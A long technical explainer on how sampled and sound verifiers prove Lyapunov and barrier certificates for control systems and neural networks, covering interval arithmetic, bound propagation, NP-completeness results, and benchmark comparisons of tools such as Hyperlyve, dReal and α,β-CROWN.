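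A guarantee based on a compression set depends on the size k of that set, and no general formula links k to n. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) uses a similar quantity, called complexity, which the user measures after solving the problem. Measuring it can take a lot of computation, because it may mean removing samples one at a time and solving a nonconvex program again each time. The difficulty of the problem may matter more than its dimension. With 1,000 trajectories, Rickard and colleagues obtained an average ε of 0.044 for a safety certificate on their two-state benchmark and 0.019 on an eight-state system. They suggest that the initial and unsafe sets were easier to separate in the larger system.

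### How large a rare region can be

Even if n changes neither N nor ε, it changes what a given ε allows. About 370,000 fresh samples without a violation give ε = 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ at β = 10⁻⁹, whatever the dimension. Suppose the samples are uniform over a box, and the certificate fails throughout a smaller box of the same proportions that has exactly this probability. Each side of the smaller box is then ε^(1/n) times the corresponding side of the domain:

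| State variables | Side of the violating box, as a share of the domain's width |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 3.8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 38% |
| 20 | 61% |

The violating region has the same probability in every row. In two dimensions, it spans only 0.7 percent of each coordinate's range. In ten dimensions, it spans 38 percent of each range, and a state inside it is unusual only because all ten coordinates fall within those intervals at once. Shrinking the ten-dimensional region to 0.7 percent of each range would require ε = 5.5 × 10⁻²², or about 4 × 10²² samples.

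The same root determines how far a violating state can be from the nearest state that passes. Mulagaleti and Del Prete use a lemma from *Learning Stability Certificates from Data* (2020) that bounds the radius of the largest ball a region of given volume can contain. In a domain of width 1 with ε = 5.6 × 10⁻⁵, that radius is at most 0.004 in two dimensions and 0.34 in ten. In ten dimensions, the certificate could therefore fail at a state about a third of the domain's width from any state where it works.

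This shape is possible, but there is no reason to expect it. The same volume could be a slab across the whole domain, 0.0056 percent as thick as the domain is wide, or millions of scattered specks. The faulty quadratic in the two-state example fails on a wedge. The shape depends on the certificate and the dynamics, and ε gives no information about it. A known Lipschitz constant and a sufficient margin would rule out the large cube, but this would require the resources already calculated.

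*Almost Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Systems* (2018) proves that trajectories still converge to a small set around the resting point even if V fails to decrease fast enough in some region, provided that region's volume is small enough. V can rise while a trajectory crosses the region, but it can end up higher overall only if the trajectory stays there for some distance and the region also contains a tube of nearby states around the path. This is impossible if the region's volume is less than the tube's.

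With the theorem, a sampled certificate can lead to a real stability result, but the permitted volume depends strongly on n. In a domain of width 1, a tube of radius 0.05 and length 0.1 has a volume of about 0.01 in two dimensions and about 6 × 10⁻¹³ in ten. The number of samples needed for an ε small enough to use the theorem could therefore again grow exponentially with dimension.

What counts as rare also depends on the sampling distribution, and uniform samples become less representative of everyday operation as n grows. In ten dimensions, 65 percent of uniform samples have at least one coordinate in the outer tenth of its range, compared with 19 percent in two dimensions. If a stable system normally keeps every coordinate within the central 38 percent of its range, only about 21 of the 370,000 uniform samples test the certificate there.

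Sampling from records of normal operation has the opposite problem. The states that follow a sensor fault or a strong gust may be so rare in those records that the certificate could fail at all of them with little effect on ε.

An engineer can draw each sample from one of the two distributions, chosen with equal probability. If the violation probability under this mixture is at most ε, it is at most 2ε under either distribution. Halving ε to compensate roughly doubles the number of samples, whatever the dimension. The mixture still gives no protection against violations at states that are rare under both.

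## How sound verifiers work and why their cost can grow exponentially

A sound verifier uses the formula for the inequality, so one calculation can rule out violations throughout a box of states, whereas a sample tests only a single point. The computation required depends on how many boxes the verifier needs, and in the worst case that number grows exponentially with the state dimension n.

### An inequality to verify

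Consider a system in which the state makes a quarter turn around the origin and halves its distance from it at each step:

x₁(k+1) = −0.5 x₂(k)

x₂(k+1) = 0.5 x₁(k)

Take V(x) = |x₁| + |x₂| as the certificate. This V is a tiny neural network. Its building block is the ReLU, a unit that returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise, and |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). The decrease condition on the square where both variables lie between −1 and 1 is

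F(x) = V(x) − V(g(x)) = |x₁| + |x₂| − |0.5x₂| − |0.5x₁| > 0

at every state except the origin. A person can see that F is simply half of V. The methods below treat the four terms separately, as they would in a large network where nothing cancels so neatly.

### Searching for a counterexample with an SMT solver

An SMT solver takes the negation of the condition and searches for a state other than the origin where F(x) ≤ 0. Abate and colleagues use two such queries, one for a state where V fails to decrease and one for a state where V is not positive.

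dReal, an SMT solver that several certificate tools use, answers such queries with interval arithmetic, which replaces each variable by its range. Take the box where x₁ lies between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1. The smallest values of the positive terms and the largest values of the subtracted ones give F ≥ 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.5. The true minimum is 0.25. The bound is loose because the calculation lets x₁ be 0.5 in one term and 1 in another. For the same reason, in an example from *Certified Global Minima for a Benchmark of Difficult Optimization Problems* (2020), interval arithmetic puts x⁴ − 4x² between −64 and 256 for x from −1 to 4, although the true range is −4 to 192.

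The solver can still discard the box by pruning, or cutting away parts that cannot contain a counterexample. A counterexample in this box would need x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂. The right-hand side is at most 1 and x₁ is at least 0.5, so x₂ is at most 0.5. The right-hand side is then at most 0.75, so x₁ is at most 0.75 and x₂ is at most 0.25. Another round lowers these upper bounds to 0.5 and 0. The right-hand side is then at most 0.25, but x₁ is at least 0.5, so the box contains no counterexample.

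*δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) sets out the theory behind dReal. The algorithm it analyzes repeats this step on a stack of boxes. It takes a box from the stack and prunes it until pruning changes nothing. If the box is empty, the algorithm goes to the next one. If what remains is wider than a preset width, the algorithm cuts it in two and puts both halves on the stack. If it is narrower, the algorithm reports a possible counterexample. If the stack runs out before that happens, no counterexample exists.

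That preset width is needed because exact answers are sometimes impossible. Once formulas can contain the sine function, no algorithm decides all of them correctly. Gao and colleagues therefore allow a small tolerance, δ. The solver returns one of two answers:

- "unsat", which means that no state satisfies the formula
- "δ-sat", which means that some state satisfies the formula after its terms are relaxed by up to δ

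An "unsat" answer is exact, so the tolerance does not make the proofs unsound, but a "δ-sat" answer may be a false alarm. In the example, the relaxed query accepts any state with F(x) ≤ δ, or equivalently |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 2δ. With δ = 0.001, the solver can report a counterexample within 0.002 of the origin even though V is valid.

The problem is worse for a quadratic V, because its decrease shrinks with the square of the distance from the resting point. The valid quadratic from the earlier two-state example falls by 0.0475(x₁² − x₁x₂ + x₂²) at each step. With δ = 0.001, false counterexamples can lie up to 0.2 from the resting point. Reducing δ to about 10⁻⁷ brings them within 0.002, but no positive δ removes them altogether.

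Users therefore leave a small neighbourhood of the resting point out of the proof. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) gives its radius as about 10⁻⁴ for FOSSIL with dReal, and uses 10⁻⁶ in its own verifier. Such a proof shows that trajectories reach the neighbourhood, but proving that they converge to the resting point needs a separate argument. Abate and colleagues avoided this gap by using only polynomial activation functions, for which an SMT solver can decide the exact formula.

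dReal can also produce a logical proof of its answer, which, according to *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014), an interactive theorem prover can easily check.

### Bounding a network between straight lines

Interval arithmetic does not track when two terms contain the same variable. Linear bound propagation, the core of the α,β-CROWN verifier that Li and colleagues describe, keeps much of that information. It bounds every nonlinear operation above and below with straight lines.

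Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u. If the whole range is positive, ReLU(z) = z, and if the whole range is negative, ReLU(z) = 0, so neither case involves any approximation. If l is negative and u is positive, the two lines are

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the range.

Now take the box where x₁ lies between 0.2 and 1 and x₂ between −1 and 1, and bound F from below:

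- x₁ is positive, so |x₁| − |0.5x₁| is exactly 0.5x₁.
- |x₂| = ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₂). With the same α for both, the lower lines αx₂ and −αx₂ add up to 0.
- |0.5x₂| = ReLU(0.5x₂) + ReLU(−0.5x₂), and both inputs range from −0.5 to 0.5. The upper lines are 0.25x₂ + 0.25 and −0.25x₂ + 0.25, which add up to 0.5.

Together these give F ≥ 0.5x₁ − 0.5 throughout the box. The minimum of a linear function over a box is easy to find by setting each variable to the lower end of its range if its coefficient is positive and to the upper end if it is negative. Here x₁ = 0.2 gives a lower bound of −0.4 on F. The true minimum of F is 0.1, so the inequality holds in this box, but the bound is too loose to prove it.

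In a deeper network, the verifier starts at the output and works backwards. It replaces each ReLU in the last layer with a line, using the lower line where the ReLU has a positive coefficient and the upper line where the coefficient is negative. It then writes the ReLU inputs in terms of the layer before and repeats the replacement until only the state variables remain. Other operations have their own bounding lines or planes, such as tangents and chords for sine. The verifier can therefore bound the controller, the dynamics and the certificate in a single calculation, which takes about as long as computing a gradient.

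The lines for a ReLU depend on l and u, so the verifier first needs bounds on the input of every ReLU. It can get them by running the same procedure on the part of the network that leads up to each ReLU.

### Splitting the undecided boxes

Branch and bound splits the undecided box in two, for instance at x₂ = 0. In the upper half, x₂ cannot be negative, so every ReLU is exact and F = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, which is at least 0.1. In the lower half, F = 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, which is also at least 0.1, so the two bounds together settle the original box.

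The simplest rule for choosing an axis is to cut the longest edge, which is the right choice here. Li and colleagues often prefer to cut the axis where the linear bound changes most across the box, though they note that this does not always help. It fails in this box. The bound 0.5x₁ − 0.5 does not contain x₂, so the rule cuts x₁ at 0.6, and the lower bounds on the two halves are still negative, at −0.4 and −0.2.

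A verifier can also split on a ReLU, treating positive and negative inputs as separate cases. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) explain in *Closing the Loop* that plain bound propagation cannot make full use of such a split, because it bounds each ReLU on its own. β-CROWN adds the split's condition to the linear bound with a multiplier, β, and α-CROWN tunes the slopes α of the lower lines. Both use gradient methods to tighten the final bound, and α,β-CROWN is named after the two parameters. Akinwande and colleagues combine ReLU splits with splits of the state at later time steps, so that one search can tighten the bounds on both the controller and nonlinear dynamics.

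Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, follow a search on a network with two inputs. The first bound is −2.1, but its accompanying counterexample is false. The verifier splits on a ReLU, gets a false counterexample in each of the two cases, and splits both again. Of the four resulting cases, two are proved, one gives another false counterexample, and the last contains a real one, which ends the search. Zhang and colleagues speed up such searches by first exploring the cases that seem most likely to contain a counterexample. The order matters much less for a valid certificate, since the verifier has to settle every case.

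The boxes do not depend on one another, so a graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of them at once.

### Where the exponential comes from

Dividing each of n axes into ten intervals gives 10ⁿ boxes of equal size, the same exponential growth as in a regular grid of points. Adaptive splitting needs fewer boxes because it splits only those that remain undecided. In the example, the boxes can be counted exactly.

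Combine several independent copies of the two-state system into one system with n state variables, and let V be the sum of all the |xᵢ|. Leave out a small cube around the origin that reaches 1/1024 in each direction. The verifier uses linear bounds and always cuts the longest edge in the middle. A variable whose range is still −1 to 1 lowers the bound on F by 0.5, and a variable with a single cut contributes nothing. So no box can pass until the verifier has cut every axis once, which produces 2ⁿ boxes. In each of those, n further cuts remove everything except a cube of half the size at the origin, and ten rounds of this reach the excluded cube. The total is 10n × 2ⁿ boxes:

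| State variables | Ten intervals per axis | Equal boxes of width 1/1024 | Adaptive splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 4.2 million | 80 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1.8 × 10¹³ | 640 |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10³³ | 102,400 |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 1.7 × 10⁶⁶ | 210 million |

Adaptive splitting uses the smallest boxes only near the origin, where F is small, so it needs far fewer boxes. But the number of boxes still more than doubles with each added variable. Parallel hardware only delays the problem, because a processor that handles 50,000 boxes at once makes up for just 15 or 16 doublings.

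Small margins also increase the number of boxes. Suppose F has a minimum value m, just above zero, and rises like the square of the distance from the point where it reaches that minimum. The difficult region, where F is below 2m, then has a radius proportional to √m. Interval arithmetic has an error proportional to the width of the box, so boxes in this region need a width proportional to m, and their number grows like (1/√m)ⁿ. In ten dimensions, a margin 100 times smaller requires 10¹⁰ times as many boxes.

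*Domain reduction techniques for global NLP and MINLP optimization* (2017) calls this build-up the cluster effect and traces its study to Du and Kearfott. The remedy is a bound whose error shrinks with the square of the box width. Boxes of width proportional to √m are then small enough, and the number needed in the difficult region no longer depends on m. *Quasi Branch and Bound for Smooth Global Optimization* (2020) reports that finding a minimum to within ε takes computation polynomial in 1/ε with the weaker kind of bound and proportional to log(1/ε) with the stronger kind. The constant of proportionality can still be exponential in n.

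The stronger kind usually requires a smooth function. When a ReLU's input changes sign inside a box, the error of the straight lines shrinks only in proportion to the box's width, as in the worked example, until a cut falls exactly on the kink.

Adaptive splitting also helps less when the margin is small over a large set of states. For example, a barrier certificate may hold only narrowly along the entire boundary of its safe set. That boundary has n − 1 dimensions, so if the verifier needs boxes a tenth of the domain's width there, it must check on the order of 10ⁿ⁻¹ boxes. A uniform grid of boxes that size would have 10ⁿ, so using larger boxes in the interior saves only about a factor of ten.

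### Proving an inequality with sums of squares

For polynomial systems, some proofs need no boxes at all. The decrease of the quadratic V in the earlier two-state example is 0.0475 times

x₁² − x₁x₂ + x₂² = (x₁ − 0.5x₂)² + 0.75x₂²

The right-hand side is a sum of squares, so it is positive at every state except the origin, and the proof covers states arbitrarily close to that resting point.

Sum-of-squares programming searches for such expressions automatically. It writes a polynomial p of degree 2k as p(x) = z(x)ᵀQz(x), where z(x) lists all products of the state variables up to degree k and Q is a symmetric matrix found by the optimizer. If Q has no negative eigenvalues, p is a sum of squares and cannot be negative. Optimizers can search over such matrices efficiently because the problem is convex.

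Q has one row for each coefficient of a general polynomial of degree k, so its size also grows polynomially with n if the degree is fixed. With 100 state variables, Q has 5,151 rows if p has degree four. If p has degree six, Q has 176,851 rows, and storing it takes about 250 gigabytes.

The sum-of-squares method is incomplete, because some polynomials are never negative yet are not sums of squares, and some stable systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function. One example is the system that Abate and colleagues certified on a disc of radius 100, which has no polynomial Lyapunov function over the whole plane. The method also does not apply directly to ReLU networks, which are not polynomials. Because the optimizer works with rounded numbers, its answer needs an exact check before it counts as a proof.

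### Why ReLU verification is NP-complete

A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem.

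The reachability problem for a ReLU network is to decide whether some input within given linear limits produces an output within other given limits. If those output limits describe a violation, such an input is a counterexample. Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange found flaws in the argument and repaired them in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022).

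Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a network. The puzzle gives a list of clauses, such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and three kinds of component:

- ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½ is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. Requiring this output to be 0 rules out all other inputs.
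- 1 − x swaps true and false.
- 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z) is 1 if at least one of x, y and z is 1, and 0 if all three are 0.

The network adds up the results for all the clauses. The total equals the number of clauses only if every clause holds, so some input produces that total exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3SAT puzzle quickly. The result holds even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. (In the 2017 version, the first component had a small tolerance and let through every value between 0 and 1.)

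The other half of the proof shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs. Once we fix which ReLUs have positive inputs, the network becomes linear, and a linear program can find a suitable input or show that none exists. A network with 20 ReLUs needs at most 2²⁰, or about a million, linear programs, regardless of the number of state variables n. Each linear program can be solved in polynomial time, so for a fixed number of ReLUs the total running time is polynomial in n.

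The number of state variables also limits the computation required. A hundred ReLUs in one hidden layer have 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable patterns of positive and negative inputs. With two state variables, however, at most 5,051 of them can occur, because each ReLU's input changes sign along a straight line and a hundred lines cut a plane into at most that many pieces. The computation grows exponentially only if the number of state variables and the number of ReLUs both increase.

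Hard cases also exist without neural networks. Gao and colleagues prove that the problem dReal solves, deciding bounded formulas up to a tolerance δ, is NP-complete when the formulas are built from addition, multiplication, exponentials and sines.

### Hyperlyve and the complexity of Lyapunov verification

Yarbrough and colleagues extend the complexity results to Lyapunov functions. Their verifier, Hyperlyve, finds every region on which a ReLU network is linear. In the example, the two axes divide the square into four regions, and V is linear in each. Hyperlyve starts in one region, crosses each of its sides to find the neighbouring regions, and repeats this until it has found them all. In a deep network, it first finds the regions that the first layer creates and then subdivides each one separately, so many processors can work at once without coordinating.

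In each region it makes two checks:

- Positivity. The minimum of a linear function over a region with flat sides is always at a corner, so Hyperlyve evaluates V at the corners. In the upper right quarter of the square, the values are 0 at the origin, 1 at two corners and 2 at the last.
- Decrease. Hyperlyve deals with continuous time, where V decreases if the slope of V times the rate of change of the state is negative. The slope is constant within a region, so only the dynamics need bounding. Hyperlyve encloses the region in a box, computes a linear bound there, tightens it with a linear program that includes the region's sides, and splits the box if the bound is still too loose.

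Yarbrough and colleagues prove that both checks are co-NP-complete for piecewise-linear Lyapunov functions. Co-NP-completeness is the counterpart of NP-completeness for questions whose "no" answers can be checked quickly. Here, a single counterexample shows that V is invalid, but a valid V may have no comparably short proof.

Checking positivity is easy once the corners are listed, so most of the computation goes into listing them. With 20 state variables, the certificate from the example has about a million regions, each with about a million corners.

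Checking the decrease condition is hard even within a single region. Yarbrough and colleagues prove this from a 1987 result by Murty and Kabadi, that deciding whether a quadratic function G is at least zero somewhere in a region with flat sides is NP-complete. They write G as a sum g₁ + … + gₙ and use these terms as the dynamics, so that xᵢ changes at the rate gᵢ(x). They choose a V that has slope 1 along every axis in the region, as |x₁| + … + |xₙ| does wherever all the variables are positive. V then changes at the rate g₁ + … + gₙ = G, so it fails to decrease exactly where G is at least zero.

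The dynamics in this construction are quadratic. If they were piecewise linear, the check in each region would be a linear program. So the proof shows that simple nonlinear dynamics alone can make verification hard, even after the verifier has dealt with every ReLU.

To show that the problem is in co-NP, Yarbrough and colleagues assume that a computer can check any counterexample quickly. They do not bound the number of digits a counterexample might need, which is one of the gaps that Sälzer and Lange found in the 2017 proof. The argument that the problem is hard does not use this assumption.

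### Easy instances of a hard problem

A worst-case result shows that any given verifier fails on some systems, but not that a particular aircraft or robot is one of them. The systems in these proofs encode logic puzzles or difficult optimization problems.

Splitting all the axes together makes the number of boxes grow exponentially, to 210 million at n = 20. The example itself is easy, because F is a sum of terms |xᵢ| − |0.5xᵢ|, each with a single variable. A verifier that used this structure could make 20 one-dimensional checks, each with a handful of intervals.

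State dimension alone is also a poor predictor of how much computation verification takes. Yarbrough and colleagues trained certificates with three hidden layers of eight ReLUs for epidemic models with 3 to 10 state variables. The number of regions ranged from 46 to 256 with no upward trend, and was 85 for three variables and 107 for ten. A robot arm with four state variables had 3,010 regions, and Hyperlyve took far longer to certify it than the ten-variable epidemic model. With n state variables, the computation needed to find the sides and corners of one region grows in the worst case like the number of ReLU boundaries to the power n/2, but on average a region has at most about 2n sides.

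The designer also has some control over how hard verification is. The complexity results apply to a verifier that must handle any V it is given, but a stable system usually has many valid Lyapunov functions, some much easier to verify than others. Li and colleagues point out that bound propagation is differentiable, so training can adjust the controller and the certificate to tighten the verifier's bounds.

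## How many dimensions sound verifiers reach in benchmarks

In benchmarks from 2025 and 2026, sound verifiers have proved Lyapunov certificates for systems with up to ten state variables. The ten-state proof took little more than a minute, but the proof for a robot arm with four state variables took almost an hour. Six tools failed to settle a spacecraft-docking problem that also has four state variables.

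### The Hyperlyve comparison

Yarbrough and colleagues compared Hyperlyve with three other tools that train a neural Lyapunov function and then prove that it is valid. FOSSIL and LyZNet use dReal for the proof, and the two-stage method from *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* uses α,β-CROWN. Each run was limited to one hour on a server with a 64-core processor. The two-stage method could also use a data-centre graphics card, which Hyperlyve does not need.

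The table gives times in seconds for a selection of the systems.

| System | State variables | FOSSIL | LyZNet | Two-stage method | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial system | 2 | 12 | 225 | 410 | 8 |
| Same system, domain ten times wider | 2 | over 1 hour | 175 | over 1 hour | 19 |
| Pendulum with neural controller | 2 | 703 | 318 | 595 | 11 |
| Lorenz system | 3 | over 1 hour | 251 | 425 | 43 |
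| Robot arm with neural controller | 4 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | failed | 3,194 |
| Epidemic model | 4 | 3 | over 1 hour | not run | 6 |
| Epidemic model | 7 | 642 | not run | not run | 13 |
| Epidemic model | 8 | over 1 hour | not run | not run | 30 |
| Epidemic model | 10 | over 1 hour | not run | not run | 77 |

FOSSIL's times on the epidemic model grow much as worst-case theory suggests. It needed 3 seconds with four state variables, 112 with five and 642 with seven, and it timed out with eight. Hyperlyve's times grow far more slowly. Checking the finished certificate took only about 3 of its 77 seconds with ten state variables, and training and checking earlier candidates presumably took the rest.

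The certificates were small. Hyperlyve's had three layers, each with eight ReLUs for the epidemic model and 14 for the robot arm. FOSSIL's had one layer of 5 to 10 neurons, and LyZNet's had two layers of 10 to 30. Yarbrough and colleagues took the sizes for those two tools from the closest examples in the tools' papers. Work with SMT solvers once typically used certificates with at most 20 or 30 neurons per layer, but verifiers based on bound propagation now handle much larger ones.

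### Why four state variables took longer than ten

Hyperlyve took 143 seconds to check the finished certificate for the robot arm, more than 40 times as long as for the ten-state epidemic model. The arm's certificate has more linear regions than the epidemic model's, but this explains only part of the difference. The Lorenz system's certificate has 10,868 regions, over three times as many as the arm's, and Hyperlyve checked it in 12 seconds. The average time per region was about 1 millisecond for the Lorenz system and 48 milliseconds for the arm.

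The difference is mainly in the dynamics. The Lorenz equations contain only sums and products of state variables. To bound the arm's acceleration, the verifier must handle sines, cosines, the inverse of a matrix that changes with the joint angles, and a neural controller with four layers of 64 neurons.

The epidemic model, on the other hand, is easy in a way that its dimension hides. Its state variables are the infected shares x₁, …, xₙ of n groups of people, each between 0 and 1. If group i recovers at rate dᵢ and catches the infection from group j at rate bᵢⱼ, then xᵢ changes at the rate

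−dᵢxᵢ + (1 − xᵢ)(bᵢ₁x₁ + … + bᵢₙxₙ)

Take V to be the total x₁ + … + xₙ. The factors 1 − xᵢ are never above 1, so V changes at a rate of at most

(b₁₁ + … + bₙ₁ − d₁)x₁ + … + (b₁ₙ + … + bₙₙ − dₙ)xₙ

If each group recovers faster than it passes on the infection, every bracket is negative and V is a valid Lyapunov function. Otherwise, a weighted total may still work, and suitable positive weights always exist if the linearized model is stable near zero infection. A linear program can find them. A model with a thousand groups would therefore need a thousand simple inequalities, and a neural network could represent the certificate with a single linear region.

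None of the tools checks for this shortcut, so the epidemic model is still a fair test of how well they handle added variables. But it is weak evidence of how they would perform on a ten-state aircraft or robot, because those systems rarely have a certificate this simple.

The size of the domain also affects verification time. The first two rows of the table concern the same two-state system, first on a square that reaches 10 in each direction and then on a rectangle that reaches 100 along one axis. FOSSIL finished in 12 seconds on the square and the two-stage method in 410 seconds, but both timed out on the rectangle. LyZNet was slightly faster on the rectangle, but it selects which region around the resting point to certify, so it may not have proved anything about most of the added area.

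A network's size also affects its number of regions more than its number of inputs does. In a separate test, Yarbrough and colleagues used Hyperlyve to list the regions of networks from other benchmarks, without proving stability. A two-input network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway had 280,217 regions, while an eight-input lunar-lander controller with two layers of 64 neurons had only 734. Another eight-input controller, with two layers of 256 neurons, had 6.4 million, and Hyperlyve took 16 minutes just to list them. Hyperlyve's good results with 24-neuron certificates therefore do not mean that it could check a large one.

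### Certificates that are almost valid

Yarbrough and colleagues also gave Hyperlyve's certificates directly to α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, the verifiers that finished first and second in the 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verification. α,β-CROWN proved the epidemic certificates with three to six state variables but timed out on those with seven to ten. Its proof times did not rise steadily with the number of variables, since it took 140 seconds with five and 22 seconds with six. Vibecheck proved only the three-state epidemic certificate, but it was faster than Hyperlyve on the Lorenz system. Neither verifier proved the robot arm certificate within an hour.

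The same experiment included invalid certificates from earlier in training. For the robot arm, an early candidate failed in 545 regions, and each verifier found a counterexample within 3 seconds. A later candidate failed in one region. Hyperlyve found the counterexample in 13 seconds, α,β-CROWN took 53 minutes, and Vibecheck found none within the hour.

Checking a nearly valid certificate can take almost as much computation as checking a valid one. The last rounds of training therefore take a lot of computation, because each new candidate fails in fewer places.

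### Larger networks for barrier functions

Bound propagation has made much larger certificates practical for systems with few state variables. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) verifies control barrier functions. These prove that, at every state in a safe region, some permitted control input keeps the system inside, but they do not show that a particular controller chooses that input.

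The method is a form of branch and bound that uses simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three) instead of boxes. It bounds the network's gradient as well as its value. Vertovec and colleagues tested it on six systems with two to four state variables, using a desktop computer with a roughly ten-year-old processor and graphics card. They proved the certificate over the whole domain for each system.

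Bound propagation took 145 seconds to verify the largest certificate, a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, but dReal timed out on it. On two smaller certificates that dReal also proved, bound propagation was more than 300 times faster, taking 1.7 seconds instead of 635 in one case.

In these results, larger networks increased the time per simplex, while additional state variables multiplied the number of simplices. Certificates with two layers of 64 neurons took roughly 1 millisecond per simplex. The largest network took 16 milliseconds per simplex but needed only 9,142 simplices. The longest run examined 3.0 million simplices in 36 minutes, although its network had only two layers of 64 neurons. That run was almost certainly the cart-pole, a cart that balances a pole and the only system in the study with four state variables. The other five runs examined between 1,432 and 25,446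 simplices.

A verifier can use fewer pieces if its bounds follow the certificate's curvature. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) limits the slope of each layer in advance and uses those limits to bound the network's second and third derivatives. Limiting the slope is only a minor restriction for a Lyapunov function V, because V stays valid when multiplied by a positive constant.

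Including curvature in the approximation can greatly reduce the number of boxes needed. The error of a straight-line approximation shrinks with the square of a box's width, while the error of one that includes curvature shrinks with the cube. If the certificate holds by a margin of 0.001 throughout a six-dimensional domain of width 1, and we ignore the constants in the error formulas, the straight-line bound needs about a billion boxes and the curvature bound about a million. The number still grows exponentially with the dimension n, but the base of the exponential is smaller.

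Wei and colleagues apply the method to six systems, including a cart-pole, a drone that moves in a vertical plane and an industrial robot arm. The standard models of all six have fewer than ten state variables. The certificates also allow for disturbances up to a known limit, such as an unknown load on the arm. In return, they prove a weaker property: the system reaches a neighbourhood of the resting point and stays there, but may not settle at the point itself.

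### Proofs over a fixed number of steps

CLIPPER, a verifier by Akinwande and colleagues, checks how a system behaves from a given set of initial states, without looking for a certificate. At each step, it computes a set that is certain to contain every state the system can reach, and it checks that these sets avoid the unsafe states or arrive at the goal. The proof covers only that initial set and the number of steps computed.

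Their main test uses 12 problems from ARCH-COMP, a competition for tools that verify control systems, on a desktop computer with a consumer graphics card. CLIPPER proved the required property in six of the eight problems where it actually holds. The largest two have six state variables:

- In a cruise-control problem, a car must keep a safe distance for 50 steps, or five seconds, behind another car that brakes. The controller has five layers of 20 ReLUs, and the proof took 0.5 seconds.
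- In an attitude-control problem, a rotating body must avoid a set of unsafe states for 30 steps. The controller has three layers of 64 neurons, and the proof took 3.5 seconds.

Two of the problems have 12 state variables. In the airplane problem the required property is false, so CLIPPER's 14.6 seconds are only the time it took to compute the reachable states. In the quadrotor problem, neither CLIPPER nor any of the five other tools in the comparison obtained a proof. All six also failed on the spacecraft-docking problem, which has only four state variables and linear dynamics, but a larger controller with two layers of 256 neurons. (For two of the tools, the reason was that they cannot handle these types of controller.)

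Two navigation problems show most clearly that verification time depends on more than dimension. They have the same robot with four state variables, obstacle and controller architecture, and differ only in how the controller was trained. CLIPPER took 865 seconds with the ordinary controller and 106 seconds with one trained to resist small changes in its inputs. CORA, another tool, took 265 seconds and 7 seconds, respectively. Li and colleagues report a similar effect for Lyapunov certificates. α,β-CROWN verified a planar drone model five times faster when they included the verifier's bounds in training.

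A large controller is not necessarily hard to verify. The controller in a car-parking problem has 500 ReLUs, but in a first pass over the reachable sets, CLIPPER found only seven whose inputs could change sign. The initial set is only 0.05 wide in each position coordinate, so the other ReLUs were effectively linear.

Systems controlled from camera images are difficult to verify even with two state variables. Akinwande and colleagues also tried an emergency-braking system whose state variables are the car's speed and its distance to an obstacle. The controller takes as input an image that a second neural network generates from the distance and four random inputs. Earlier work had divided the possible states into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 undecided. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these, and 2,752 remained undecided after 120 hours on a data-centre graphics card.

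The number of state variables can also differ from the number of dimensions a verifier has to search. The cruise-control problem has six state variables, but two have fixed initial values, so the initial set has only four dimensions. Contraction certificates, which prove that neighbouring trajectories move closer together, can require a search over more dimensions than the system has states. In the formulation by Li and colleagues, the verifier has to cover every state together with every small displacement from it, so a ten-state system requires a search over 20 variables.

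### Proving a large system in parts

The epidemic model suggests how a proof could cover hundreds of state variables. Suppose a system consists of N parts, each with its own function Vᵢ that is zero at the part's resting point and positive elsewhere. For each part, a verifier proves that Vᵢ changes at a rate of at most

−aᵢVᵢ + the sum of cᵢⱼVⱼ over the parts j that affect part i

The number aᵢ measures how strongly part i returns to rest, and cᵢⱼ measures how much part j disturbs it. To combine the results, one looks for positive weights w₁, …, w_N such that, for every part j,

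w₁c₁ⱼ + … + w_Nc_Nⱼ < wⱼaⱼ

where cᵢⱼ is zero if part j does not affect part i. The weighted total w₁V₁ + … + w_NV_N then decreases, and the whole system is stable. The epidemic proof is the special case in which each part is one group of people and Vᵢ = xᵢ.

Each inequality contains only one part's state variables and those of the parts that affect it. If there are 100 parts with two state variables each, and two other parts affect each one, the verifier makes 100 checks in six dimensions instead of one check in 200. Combining the checks takes a linear program with 100 weights. Apart from the linear program, the computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of parts, as long as the added parts are of the same kind.

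Yarbrough and colleagues cite *Compositionally verifiable vector neural Lyapunov functions for stability analysis of interconnected nonlinear systems* (2024), in which the developers of LyZNet apply this idea to neural certificates.

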